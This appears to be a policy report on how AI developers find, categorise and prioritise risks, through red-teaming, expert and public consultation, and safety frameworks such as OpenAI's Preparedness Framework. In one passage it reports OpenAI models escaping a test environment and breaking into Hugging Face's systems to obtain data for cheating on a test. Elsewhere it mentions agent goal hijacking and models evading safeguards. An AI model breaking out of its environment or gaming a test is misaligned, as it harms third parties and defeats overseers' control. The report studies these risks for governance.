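Once a category exists, a developer can turn it into a test that is easy to repeat. For example, open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in how the system handled self-harm imagery and images that could spread misinformation. OpenAI started with the testers' requests in selected areas and had GPT-4 write more like them. It then used an automated classifier to check whether the system refused or suitably rewrote the requests that broke OpenAI's policy.

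OpenAI still reuses findings in this way. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming. OpenAI also checks whether new models resist the methods of evading safeguards that testers found in earlier rounds.

A repeatable test can show whether a fix has lasted, but it detects only harms that somebody has already described. Other teams that reuse it may inherit its limits. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners described building new methods on existing datasets, one of which had 14 harm categories. Another practitioner considered a dataset representative because it contained samples from every category in a published taxonomy. The resulting tests were diverse within those categories but overlooked risks outside them.

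Organisations can also put too much emphasis on finding new risks. *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, found that staff who know a taxonomy often strengthen a system against the listed risks before testing begins. Testers then find fewer problems in the known categories, and managers encourage them to find something new. One tester's team was told to avoid strategies it had used before. This favours discovery but leaves less time to test known weaknesses thoroughly.

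### When red-teaming adds to a taxonomy

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, or running a fixed set of questions on many models. Benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined, while a red team can explore a model's new ability, help define the harm it might cause and build the first tests for that harm.

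The team advises starting with possible real-world effects and working back to how they could happen. It describes each case by the system, the person using it, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

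In one operation, the testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. The team was also developing guidelines for such tests with Microsoft researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. For each area of harm, the guidelines describe scenarios to test, acceptable and risky responses, and the possible effects on the user by severity. Mental health was already a familiar concern, but the guidelines could help turn a vague worry into categories that other testers can use.

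Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in AI agents, published in April 2025, is a clearer case of red-teaming changing a taxonomy. AI agents are systems that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that the red team started with failures it had found in the company's own agents, asked other departments to check the list, and then interviewed outside practitioners.

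Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after another year of testing. The company reported that the tests confirmed some of its predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. One new category, "session context contamination", covers cases in which misleading material early in a session distorts the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks alarming. Another, "goal hijacking", separates the redirection of an agent's aim from the broader category of a compromised agent. A taxonomy can grow because testers see something new or because they learn that one heading covered two problems.

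Red-teaming was one of four reasons Microsoft gave for the update. The others were the rapid spread of open-source agents, security flaws in the software that connects agents to tools, and the arrival of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Some of the new categories might therefore have appeared without red-teaming. All seven concern security, as expected from a security team, so the update added no category for an agent that harms people while working as its owner intended.

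*StepSafe* (2026), a paper on teaching AI systems when to intervene in an agent's work, used red-teaming with a fixed taxonomy. The red-teaming added 512 examples of unsafe behaviour to the training data, mostly of kinds that agents had rarely shown before. The share of reporting faults, for instance, rose 7.9-fold. Environmental harm and faulty governing instructions still had almost no examples.

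### Is red-teaming too poorly defined?

Feffer and colleagues (2024) argued that companies and governments used "red-teaming" for activities with little in common. The six exercises they examined differed in purpose, testers, access and what happened to the results. Only three published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none gave its full cost. All six found problems, but none led a developer to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

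Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming had in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. But they objected to presenting it as an answer to every risk, which they said came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which harms it is meant to find, what blind spots the team may have and who is responsible for fixes.

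Ahmad and colleagues, who cite this paper, agree that red-teaming alone is not enough. They add that its results go out of date as a model changes, and that the work is expensive and can distress testers. They also expect red-teaming to become harder as models improve, because testers will need more knowledge to judge the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues presented their way of describing cases as a step toward common standards, but warned that a single framework is often too restrictive.

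*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) defines AI red-teaming as a specialised form of red-teaming in computer security, which already has shared methods for modelling attackers. The paper accepts that the practice must expand, because security teams mainly consider harm to organisations and AI can also affect people's mental health. This definition would make directed tests easier to compare, but it is less suitable for finding unlisted harms, because many of them have no attacker to model.

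Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming has become too narrow. They want separate exercises for the model and for the whole system, and they want the system exercise to begin before the system is built. At that stage a team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who might be affected and what new problems the product could create. Policy specialists and experts in the field where the product would be used would take part alongside engineers. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) similarly argues that testers should prompt the model and also think critically about the organisation that builds it and the society that uses it.

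The broader version is more likely to find harms that involve other people and institutions. But because it includes business plans, user behaviour and social effects, it is even harder to define and to compare with another company's exercise. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing what it asked testers to do. Feffer and colleagues recommended this in 2026, and suggested describing the instructions in general terms where the exact wording would be dangerous to release.

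### What short sessions cannot show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had limited access or resources. A longer list of findings does not by itself show how many kinds of harm remain undiscovered. A single tester, however skilled, cannot find some harms in a short session.

Short red-teaming sessions can miss harms that take months of use to develop. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance on an AI companion, including reduced autonomy and distress when something disrupts the relationship. It separately lists 35 harmful outcomes for individuals, relationships and society, without assuming that overreliance caused them. A tester can play a lonely user for an hour and see whether the chatbot encourages dependence, but is unlikely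 to become dependent in that time. In the bromide case, a tester might have noticed the missing warning on the first day, but the poisoning followed three months of taking bromide.

Other harms become visible only across many users or many answers. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, because a single picture of a male boss is little evidence of bias. A program that repeats prompts can reveal a statistical pattern like this, but it cannot easily reproduce what happens when many people use a model at once and affect one another. For example, thirty students may each get a good essay from a model, but if the essays are similar, their teacher has a problem that a tester would not see in any one conversation.

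A session with a model also doesn't show how other organisations will respond to it. Even if testers found that a homework chatbot refused to write whole essays, a school could still punish an honest pupil because a faulty detector flagged their work as AI-written. The pupil may never have used the chatbot, so there might be no conversation for a red team to examine. To find this harm before release, testers would have to ask teachers and school leaders what they would do once pupils had the product.

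## Consulting outside experts and affected people

A developer can ask teachers how schools would respond to a homework chatbot. It can also consult specialists in fields such as education or weapons, or a sample of the public. The table lists the main methods by how much influence they give outsiders, from least to most. The order is approximate because a developer can ignore the results of any of them.

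| Method | Who takes part | What they produce | Who decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Specialists the developer picks | Advice and commissioned studies | The developer |
| Structured expert survey | A large panel of specialists | Ratings, with reasons | The organisers |
| Workshop or tabletop exercise | Specialists from several fields | Scenarios and proposed categories | The organisers |
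| Scenario writing | Members of the public | Stories about possible harms | The researchers who sort the stories |
| Public deliberation | A sample of the public | Statements, and votes on them | The voters, within the organisers' rules |
| Human-rights impact assessment | People whose rights a system could affect | Missing harms, views on severity and remedies | The project team, with those people involved |

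### Private advice from specialists

Developers commission studies from outside experts, collaborate with universities and discuss severe risks with governments, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some also recruit external red-teamers. In October 2025 OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members advise it on what counts as healthy use of its products. OpenAI chose the members and remains responsible for its own decisions.

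Advice on how a model should behave is different from advice on which risks to list. If a council member explains how ChatGPT should answer a lonely teenager, OpenAI can retrain the model without changing its taxonomy. To act on an argument that emotional dependence needs its own category, OpenAI would have to define the category and decide which cases belong in it. The council's task of describing healthy use is closer to advice on behaviour.

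Developers have reasons to rely on specialists for weapons and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that there is little history from which to estimate these risks, so numerical estimates often come from experts. It also argues that most countries recognise such dangers, whereas culture can shape how people see other AI risks. Secrecy is another reason, because a detailed account of how to use a model to make a weapon might help an attacker.

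These are good reasons to ask a virologist about laboratory work and to keep the answer private. A developer can still publish the names of the risks it considered, the kinds of experts it consulted and its reasons for rejecting suggestions. Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit, which the Forum says "requires inclusive public discourse".

### The Delphi method

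In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show them how the whole panel answered and why, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to be real.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three rounds. Most questions went only to experts who knew the subject, so between 34 and 163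 experts rated each risk.

Each expert estimated the severity of each risk over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The chance was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Competition between AI developers, which has few entries in the Repository, had the same average severity as those two.

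The percentages are averages of the panel's estimates and may be too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about that risk. The panel was also 79% European or North American.

The experts agreed most about which groups were vulnerable and which were responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The panel considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the most responsibility. However, members of the public could join the panel only if they also qualified as experts.

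A Delphi survey like this one is better at ranking risks than finding them, because the panel rates a list the organisers supply. The survey included possible harm to AI systems, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, institutions and their surroundings. Experts found the risk hard to rate, and the researchers left it out of their main figures. The form of the question also affected the ranking of more familiar harms. Overreliance and unsafe use, which would include the bromide case, ranked 20th for severity but 8th when all the experts named their three greatest concerns.

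Results also depend on which experts the organisers recruit. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and harms that AI had already caused, while the safety papers mostly tried to anticipate dangers from new capabilities. The researchers used a language model as judge and classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. A panel drawn mainly from one field would probably rank the same risks differently from a panel drawn from the other.

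### Workshops and tabletop exercises

A workshop gives experts more freedom than a questionnaire because they can propose their own categories. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) cites workshops in which Irene Solaiman and colleagues brought together researchers, companies, governments and civil society groups. The organisers still chose the participants and wrote the resulting list of social effects to evaluate, which included concentration of authority and effects on labour and creativity.

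Tabletop exercises could help identify harms that arise through institutions, because participants have to make decisions in a role. Suppose one person plays a head teacher who has just heard that pupils are cheating with chatbots, and another plays a company selling software to detect AI-written text. Within an afternoon, they might see how an honest pupil could be falsely accused. The exercise would work best if the person playing the head teacher had run a school.

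### Stories written by the public

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends involving users and affected communities because evaluators need to understand how people use a general-purpose system. One way to involve them is to ask them for stories about the future. Kieslich and colleagues considered most earlier methods top-down because experts or a ready-made framework shaped the answers. They wanted to see what people would write without a framework.

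Researchers asked people in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words on how AI that generates text or images could harm the news environment in five years. They collected 52 stories from each of three groups. After removing stories that were off topic or probably written by a chatbot, they had 35 from news consumers, 41 from content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 from technology developers. They then developed categories from the stories and agreed on a final scheme.

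All three groups wrote about lost jobs, fake news, poorer journalism and a more divided society. Harm to well-being, such as depression after online harassment, came up mostly in the news consumers' stories. The researchers attributed the few security concerns to technology developers, although one of their own examples, a hacked radio station, came from a news consumer.

The study's instructions weaken this evidence that different people think of different harms. The researchers told news consumers to make their main character a news consumer, and technology developers to make theirs a technology developer. Personal distress fits naturally into a story about an ordinary reader, whoever writes it. The comparison would be stronger if some people in each group had written about a character from another group.

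*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) describes a similar exercise with 106 people in the United States, who could write about benefits as well as harms. Forty stories described harm to individuals, including isolation, dependence on chatbots and loss of critical thinking. Twenty-six described harm to society, including one in which people had fewer children because chatbots had isolated them. Another participant feared that machines in the wrong positions "may well end up punishing honest human work". This resembles the false accusation at school, although the participant may have meant something broader.

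White participants described harms in 59% of their stories, compared with 44% for other participants. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers called the analysis exploratory because the sample was small.

### Do experts and the public name different harms?

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited to balance ethnic groups and ages. Each participant chose a task that AI might change drastically, then described what could happen if people misused the AI or if it worked badly. For misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological effects, such as manipulation, and 33% mentioned economic ones. For poor performance, the most common answers were economic harm (34%) and physical harm (30%).

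The researchers compared these answers with the categories from Solaiman's work. Members of the public added distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress, while experts paid more attention to environmental impact and to the people who label data. Between 5% and 6% of participants mentioned distrust of institutions, for example patients losing trust in doctors. This suggests that a survey can identify harms that work through institutions, but only if it is large enough to reach the few people who think of them. Some of the difference may also come from the format, because the experts behind the published taxonomy had not answered the same questions.

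The form of a question can also limit what participants can add. In *ECHO* (2025), people read short scenarios about biased AI systems and choose up to two harms from a set of options. Their answers show whom they expect a system to hurt, but they have little chance to name a harm that the researchers left out. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some survey participants read about a use of AI and say what could go wrong, while others read about a failure and describe its consequences. The first task is better suited to finding failures that researchers haven't listed.

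### Combining people with a language model

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) tried to make it easier to think about many affected groups at once. It opens with a case from August 2020, when the British government used an algorithm to predict grades for exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. About 40% of students got lower grades than expected, and poorer students suffered most. After protests the government withdrew the grades, but universities then had to cope with unexpected numbers of students.

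One method uses a grid with a row for each affected group and a column for each kind of error. In a hiring system, the groups might include the applicant, the applicant's family and future applicants. For each cell, software writes a short scenario that puts the reader in that group's position and ends with an unfinished sentence about how the error may harm them. Crowdworkers and a language model complete the sentence, and the system's developers review the answers.

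The researchers tested the method on five systems with 98 crowdworkers and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. They got 4,113 answers, of which 7% were nonsense or described no harm. They then counted how many different types of harm each source had found per affected group:

| System | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating online content | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
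| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Approving loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The crowd and GPT-3 found similar numbers of harms but emphasised different ones. People wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals of social groups, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities. This helps explain why the two together found more harms than either alone. However, the combined set also contained about twice as many answers, which would probably have raised the count even if both sources had emphasised the same harms.

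This method would work well for a detector of AI-written text. The cell where the row for pupils meets the column for false alarms would cover honest pupils accused of cheating. But a developer thinking about its own chatbot might not choose to study the detector in the first place.

Buçinca and colleagues also showed the results to nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI. The participants thought they would otherwise have missed some of the harms and affected groups listed, but they disagreed about whether to consult such a list before or after thinking for themselves. They also warned that developers might no longer struggle to come up with ideas but instead get tired of reviewing them.

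*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) explains that organisations often can't assemble representative groups of users, regulators and marginalised people, and explores brainstorming by AI agents. The *AHA!* results suggest that a model's ideas are a useful addition to people's, but the results are weak evidence that organisations can leave people out.

### Public deliberation at Anthropic

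*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public helped write a "constitution", a set of principles for training a language model. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The participants were 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. All had some familiarity with generative AI, because people without it had struggled with the task in a pilot.

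Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had written 21 statements to start the process. They removed contributions that were duplicated, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

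To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, with different voting patterns. The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statement that 95% of one group but only 40% of the other agree with scores 0.38, even if a majority of all participants agree with it. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.723, so the first statement would have just missed it.

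*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, since neither large group can simply outvote the other, but it gives much less protection to a small minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score about 0.90 and pass easily.

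Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The first model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did about as well as the second in language and mathematics. The company later adopted at least one result of this research, a principle on respect for disability rights, which it reported in its model card for Claude 3 in March 2024.

The participants were advising Anthropic on how a model should behave. A principle such as "The AI should never sexually harass users" implies a risk, but somebody would have to turn it into a category with a definition and a test. The process also filtered out concerns that changing the model could not address. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model that ability. They would presumably also have removed a statement that schools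 should not punish pupils based only on a detector's result.

### Human-rights impact assessment

In a human-rights impact assessment, a team starts with the rights people already have and asks how a system could affect them. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) proposes a detailed version in which the team goes through 20 prompts about possible harms, grouped under principles such as human dignity. Harms to dignity include humiliating someone or deceiving them with a machine that seems human.

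Grouping harms this way makes it easier for the team and the people affected to notice gaps in the list. They can also discuss how severe each harm is, how to prevent it and how to put it right. In the school, a heading on fair treatment might lead a pupil to ask what evidence the school needs and whether pupils can appeal. Neither question is about the chatbot, so the team would not find them by testing the model. This method gives affected people the clearest opportunity of any in the table to add to the list, provided the team accepts what they add.

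### Has consultation changed any taxonomies?

A common objection to consultation is that it can make a developer's decisions look legitimate without changing them. The best test is whether outsiders' input led a developer to add, remove or redefine a category, but published examples of this are hard to find.

Consultation changed a developer's rules for its model in the case of the disability principle. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe on their survey's severity scale from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot in which six experts explained their thinking aloud. They did so because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Solaiman's workshops helped produce a list of categories. None of these examples is a change to a frontier developer's own list of risks.

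Microsoft interviewed outside practitioners for its 2025 taxonomy of agent failures, but it did not list outsiders' advice among its reasons for the 2026 update. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI revised the risks in their safety frameworks as their understanding developed, but it does not link the changes to particular consultations.

The objection therefore seems fair as a criticism of what developers publish, but it is less certain as a claim about what they do, because private advice may have changed a list without any public record. Developers could settle this by publishing the list before and after a consultation, with a reason for each suggestion they rejected. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they released the public's statements and votes, along with examples of statements that were not included.

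### Choosing which risks to name

Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, make a more basic criticism from a human-rights perspective. They argue that risk reflects human choices about "what to name, measure, and address", although people treat it as an objective property of AI models. Companies build taxonomies for their own purposes, such as setting priorities and complying with regulations. Words like "safeguards" and "mitigations" direct attention to technical fixes and away from people's rights and who should compensate them for harm.

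In one of their examples, from 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data for cheating on the test. News reports described a "rogue" or out-of-control AI. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, although they identified several human decisions that had contributed to the incident. A developer that files the case under "loss of control" will probably try to train a better-behaved model, while one that files it under "poor supervision of tests" may look at its managers and what it owes Hugging Face.

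The Frontier Model Forum would presumably reply that countries broadly agree about the most severe dangers. That agreement is a good reason to include biological weapons, but it doesn't show that a developer is right to leave something else out. Even a careful expert survey involves comparisons that expertise can't settle. Saeri and colleagues put deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy on one scale, and asked how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. They acknowledged that the levels on their scale might not match across different kinds of harm.

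Domino and Weedon show that somebody has to make these judgements, but not which risks belong on a list. Consulting more people doesn't remove the need for judgement, because in every method described here someone decides whom to invite, and usually which answers count as relevant. A developer that consults only weapons experts has already judged which harms matter most, even if it accepts all their advice.

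## Choosing which risks a safety framework tracks

Developers are more selective about the risks they track than about those they list in a broad catalogue, which takes little effort to extend. Tracking a risk commits a developer to testing for it at every major release, to adding safeguards if a model scores too high, and possibly to delaying the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a safety framework the company first published in December 2023, sets out five criteria for choosing which risks to track.

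### Five criteria and four features

OpenAI's staff begin with a "holistic risk assessment". They combine internal research with comments from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and governments, and ask whether a capability creates a real risk of severe harm. If it does, OpenAI may make it a Tracked Category, which it measures for every release the framework covers, or a Research Category, which it studies further. For each Tracked Category, staff write a threat model and set capability thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews and approves the threat models.

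A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if its risk meets all five criteria. Two months after OpenAI published them, the Frontier Model Forum described four features of the risks for which safety frameworks are most useful. The two lists match closely, with one exception:

| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | Nearest feature in the Forum's list |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | Credibility |
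| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm | None |
| Severe | At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm | Severity and scale |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that attacker | Heightened marginal risk |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Velocity and irreversibility |

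Requiring a plausible pathway to harm keeps staff from investigating every imaginable disaster. The Forum points out that a credible risk can still be unlikely, and that developers have to allow for realistic progress in AI without becoming too speculative. Testers can also use the pathway to decide which abilities to examine.

Both lists include severity because attention is limited. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention proportionate to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. The Forum adds that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

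The "net new" criterion excludes harms that people could cause just as easily with older tools. If a search engine helps an attacker as much as a chatbot does, withholding the chatbot achieves little. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline. The Forum describes two ways to set a baseline. A developer can fix it at one date, which is consistent but may hold the developer back if competitors are less careful. Or it can compare its model with whatever is available at the time, but then each company can add a little risk and describe it as small, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

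OpenAI's framework mixes these approaches. It fixes the baseline for help with biological weapons at 2021, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to relax them only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, to announce the change publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

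Speed and irreversibility matter because they determine whether a company can safely wait for a harm to appear before responding. The Forum argues that fast, irreversible harms give few warning signs, so developers may have no time to react once one begins. Developers can in principle correct slower harms after release, but only if somebody is watching for those harms and can recognise them.

Only OpenAI's list requires a risk to be measurable. The reason is fairly clear from the rest of its framework, which uses test results to help decide when safeguards become compulsory. If nobody could measure whether a risk had reached a threshold, that decision would rest entirely on judgement. Unlike the other four criteria, measurability describes the state of testing rather than how dangerous the risk is.

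### How much harm counts as severe

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A year later, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses much lower figures. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this second document on 28 May as an explanation of how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

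California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

| Source of the threshold | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
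| Britain's National Risk Register ("catastrophic") | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| California's Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |

The financial threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times the one in its compliance document. The compliance document would cover the risk that criminals use a model to attack a chain of hospitals and 80 patients die while the computers are down. That attack alone would fall far short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

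The phrase "single incident", by contrast, excludes harm spread across many small incidents. Suppose several thousand people poisoned themselves over a year, as the man who took bromide did, after reading similar answers from a chatbot. The total could reach the Preparedness Framework's figure for people gravely injured, but no single incident would involve more than 50 people. OpenAI would probably still not track the risk, because it could correct the answers once it noticed the pattern, so the harm would not be irremediable.

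A lower severity threshold does not necessarily make the tests stricter. A model reaches the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known weapon. The compliance document's second tier uses almost the same wording, including the comparison with tools from 2021, and its third tier repeats the older "Critical" threshold. The cyberattack tiers also closely follow the older thresholds. So although the legal definition covers much smaller disasters, OpenAI watches for much the same abilities. In these two areas, the lower severity threshold affects what the company must describe more than when it flags a model.

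### Which risks the law says developers must cover

California's definition limits the kind of risk as well as its size. The incident has to involve a model that does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
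- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available from other sources in much the same form. This exclusion resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion. The definition is also a closed list, so if a developer found a new route to mass harm that involved none of the listed actions, the risk would not be catastrophic under the law.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines an open search with a compulsory list. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and has signatories identify "systemic" risks in these steps:

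1. They compile a list of risks that could come from the model, under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to consider outside research, experience with similar models, past incidents and information from the EU's AI Office.
2. They analyse the nature of each risk and its sources, such as the model's capabilities and tendencies and the ways in which people can get access to it.
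3. They decide which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. They add four specified risks whatever the search has found: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
5. They develop scenarios for every risk they have identified.

Under OpenAI's framework, a risk must be instantaneous or irremediable to qualify. The Code lists high speed, difficulty of reversal and a tendency to cascade among several characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, so a slow harm could still qualify. A developer also has to identify a risk before working out how to measure it.

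In practice, the open search may add little. OpenAI's compliance document describes a holistic process with many sources of information, but the risk categories it lists as currently addressed are the Code's four specified risks. If OpenAI considered a fifth, such as damage to public mental health, the document does not name it or explain why OpenAI left it out.

Developers' early choices may also have shaped what the law requires. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. A risk that companies left out could easily have been missing from the laws too. Persuasion is an exception, because the EU required developers to track manipulation shortly after OpenAI had stopped tracking it.

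### Help with biological weapons

Biological weapons fit OpenAI's criteria well. The pathway to harm begins with someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological agent. A model explains how and helps fix failed laboratory work, the person succeeds, and people fall ill after the agent is released. Each step in this pathway is easy to describe, and a safeguard could interrupt several of them.

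To measure biological risk, OpenAI divides the process of creating a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists write questions about each stage, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. Testers also check whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. It runs automated tests first and can follow them with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

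These tests only approximate the danger, so "measurable" means something weaker here than it does for the strength of a bridge. A model might answer every question about a procedure while a novice using it still fails in the lab, or it might do badly on the questions and still give the one piece of advice the novice needed. OpenAI accepts that a test result is a lower bound on what users may eventually get from a model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it lacked direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

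The risk is severe because of its worst cases. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as those in the US health authorities' highest category, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI writes that the spread of this ability could cause millions of deaths. The criterion requires only one plausible threat model this severe in an area, so OpenAI can track chemical weapons in the same category even though it expects them to be less severe and gives biological tests priority.

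Help for novices is net new if someone with basic training could not have done the same with the tools of 2021. The harm would also be very hard to remedy, because a contagious agent can keep spreading after its release, and OpenAI notes that society has few safeguards against a new agent. The case is probably weakest on how much the model contributes, which tests of knowledge alone cannot settle, but no criterion clearly excludes the risk.

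### Political persuasion, from 2023 to 2026

Persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked in its first framework, along with cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, that version dates from 18 December 2023, and its risk levels could limit development or release. The four levels ran from low to critical. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025).

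A model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. In its system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness in text just inside the medium range. If the rating had been high, the next level up, the framework would have prevented a release until OpenAI had reduced the risk.

The second version removed persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI explained that it believed many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria for a framework about severe harm. It did not say which criteria they failed. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion instead through its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse such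 as influence operations. It was also supporting state laws on labelling the origin of digital content.

Fortune reported that several experts praised the new framework's clearer categories and its greater emphasis on new dangers, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others voiced concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion risk but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking it, and quoted the old critical threshold in reply. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest would be dangerous well beyond elections.

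That reply seems strong if one works through the criteria:

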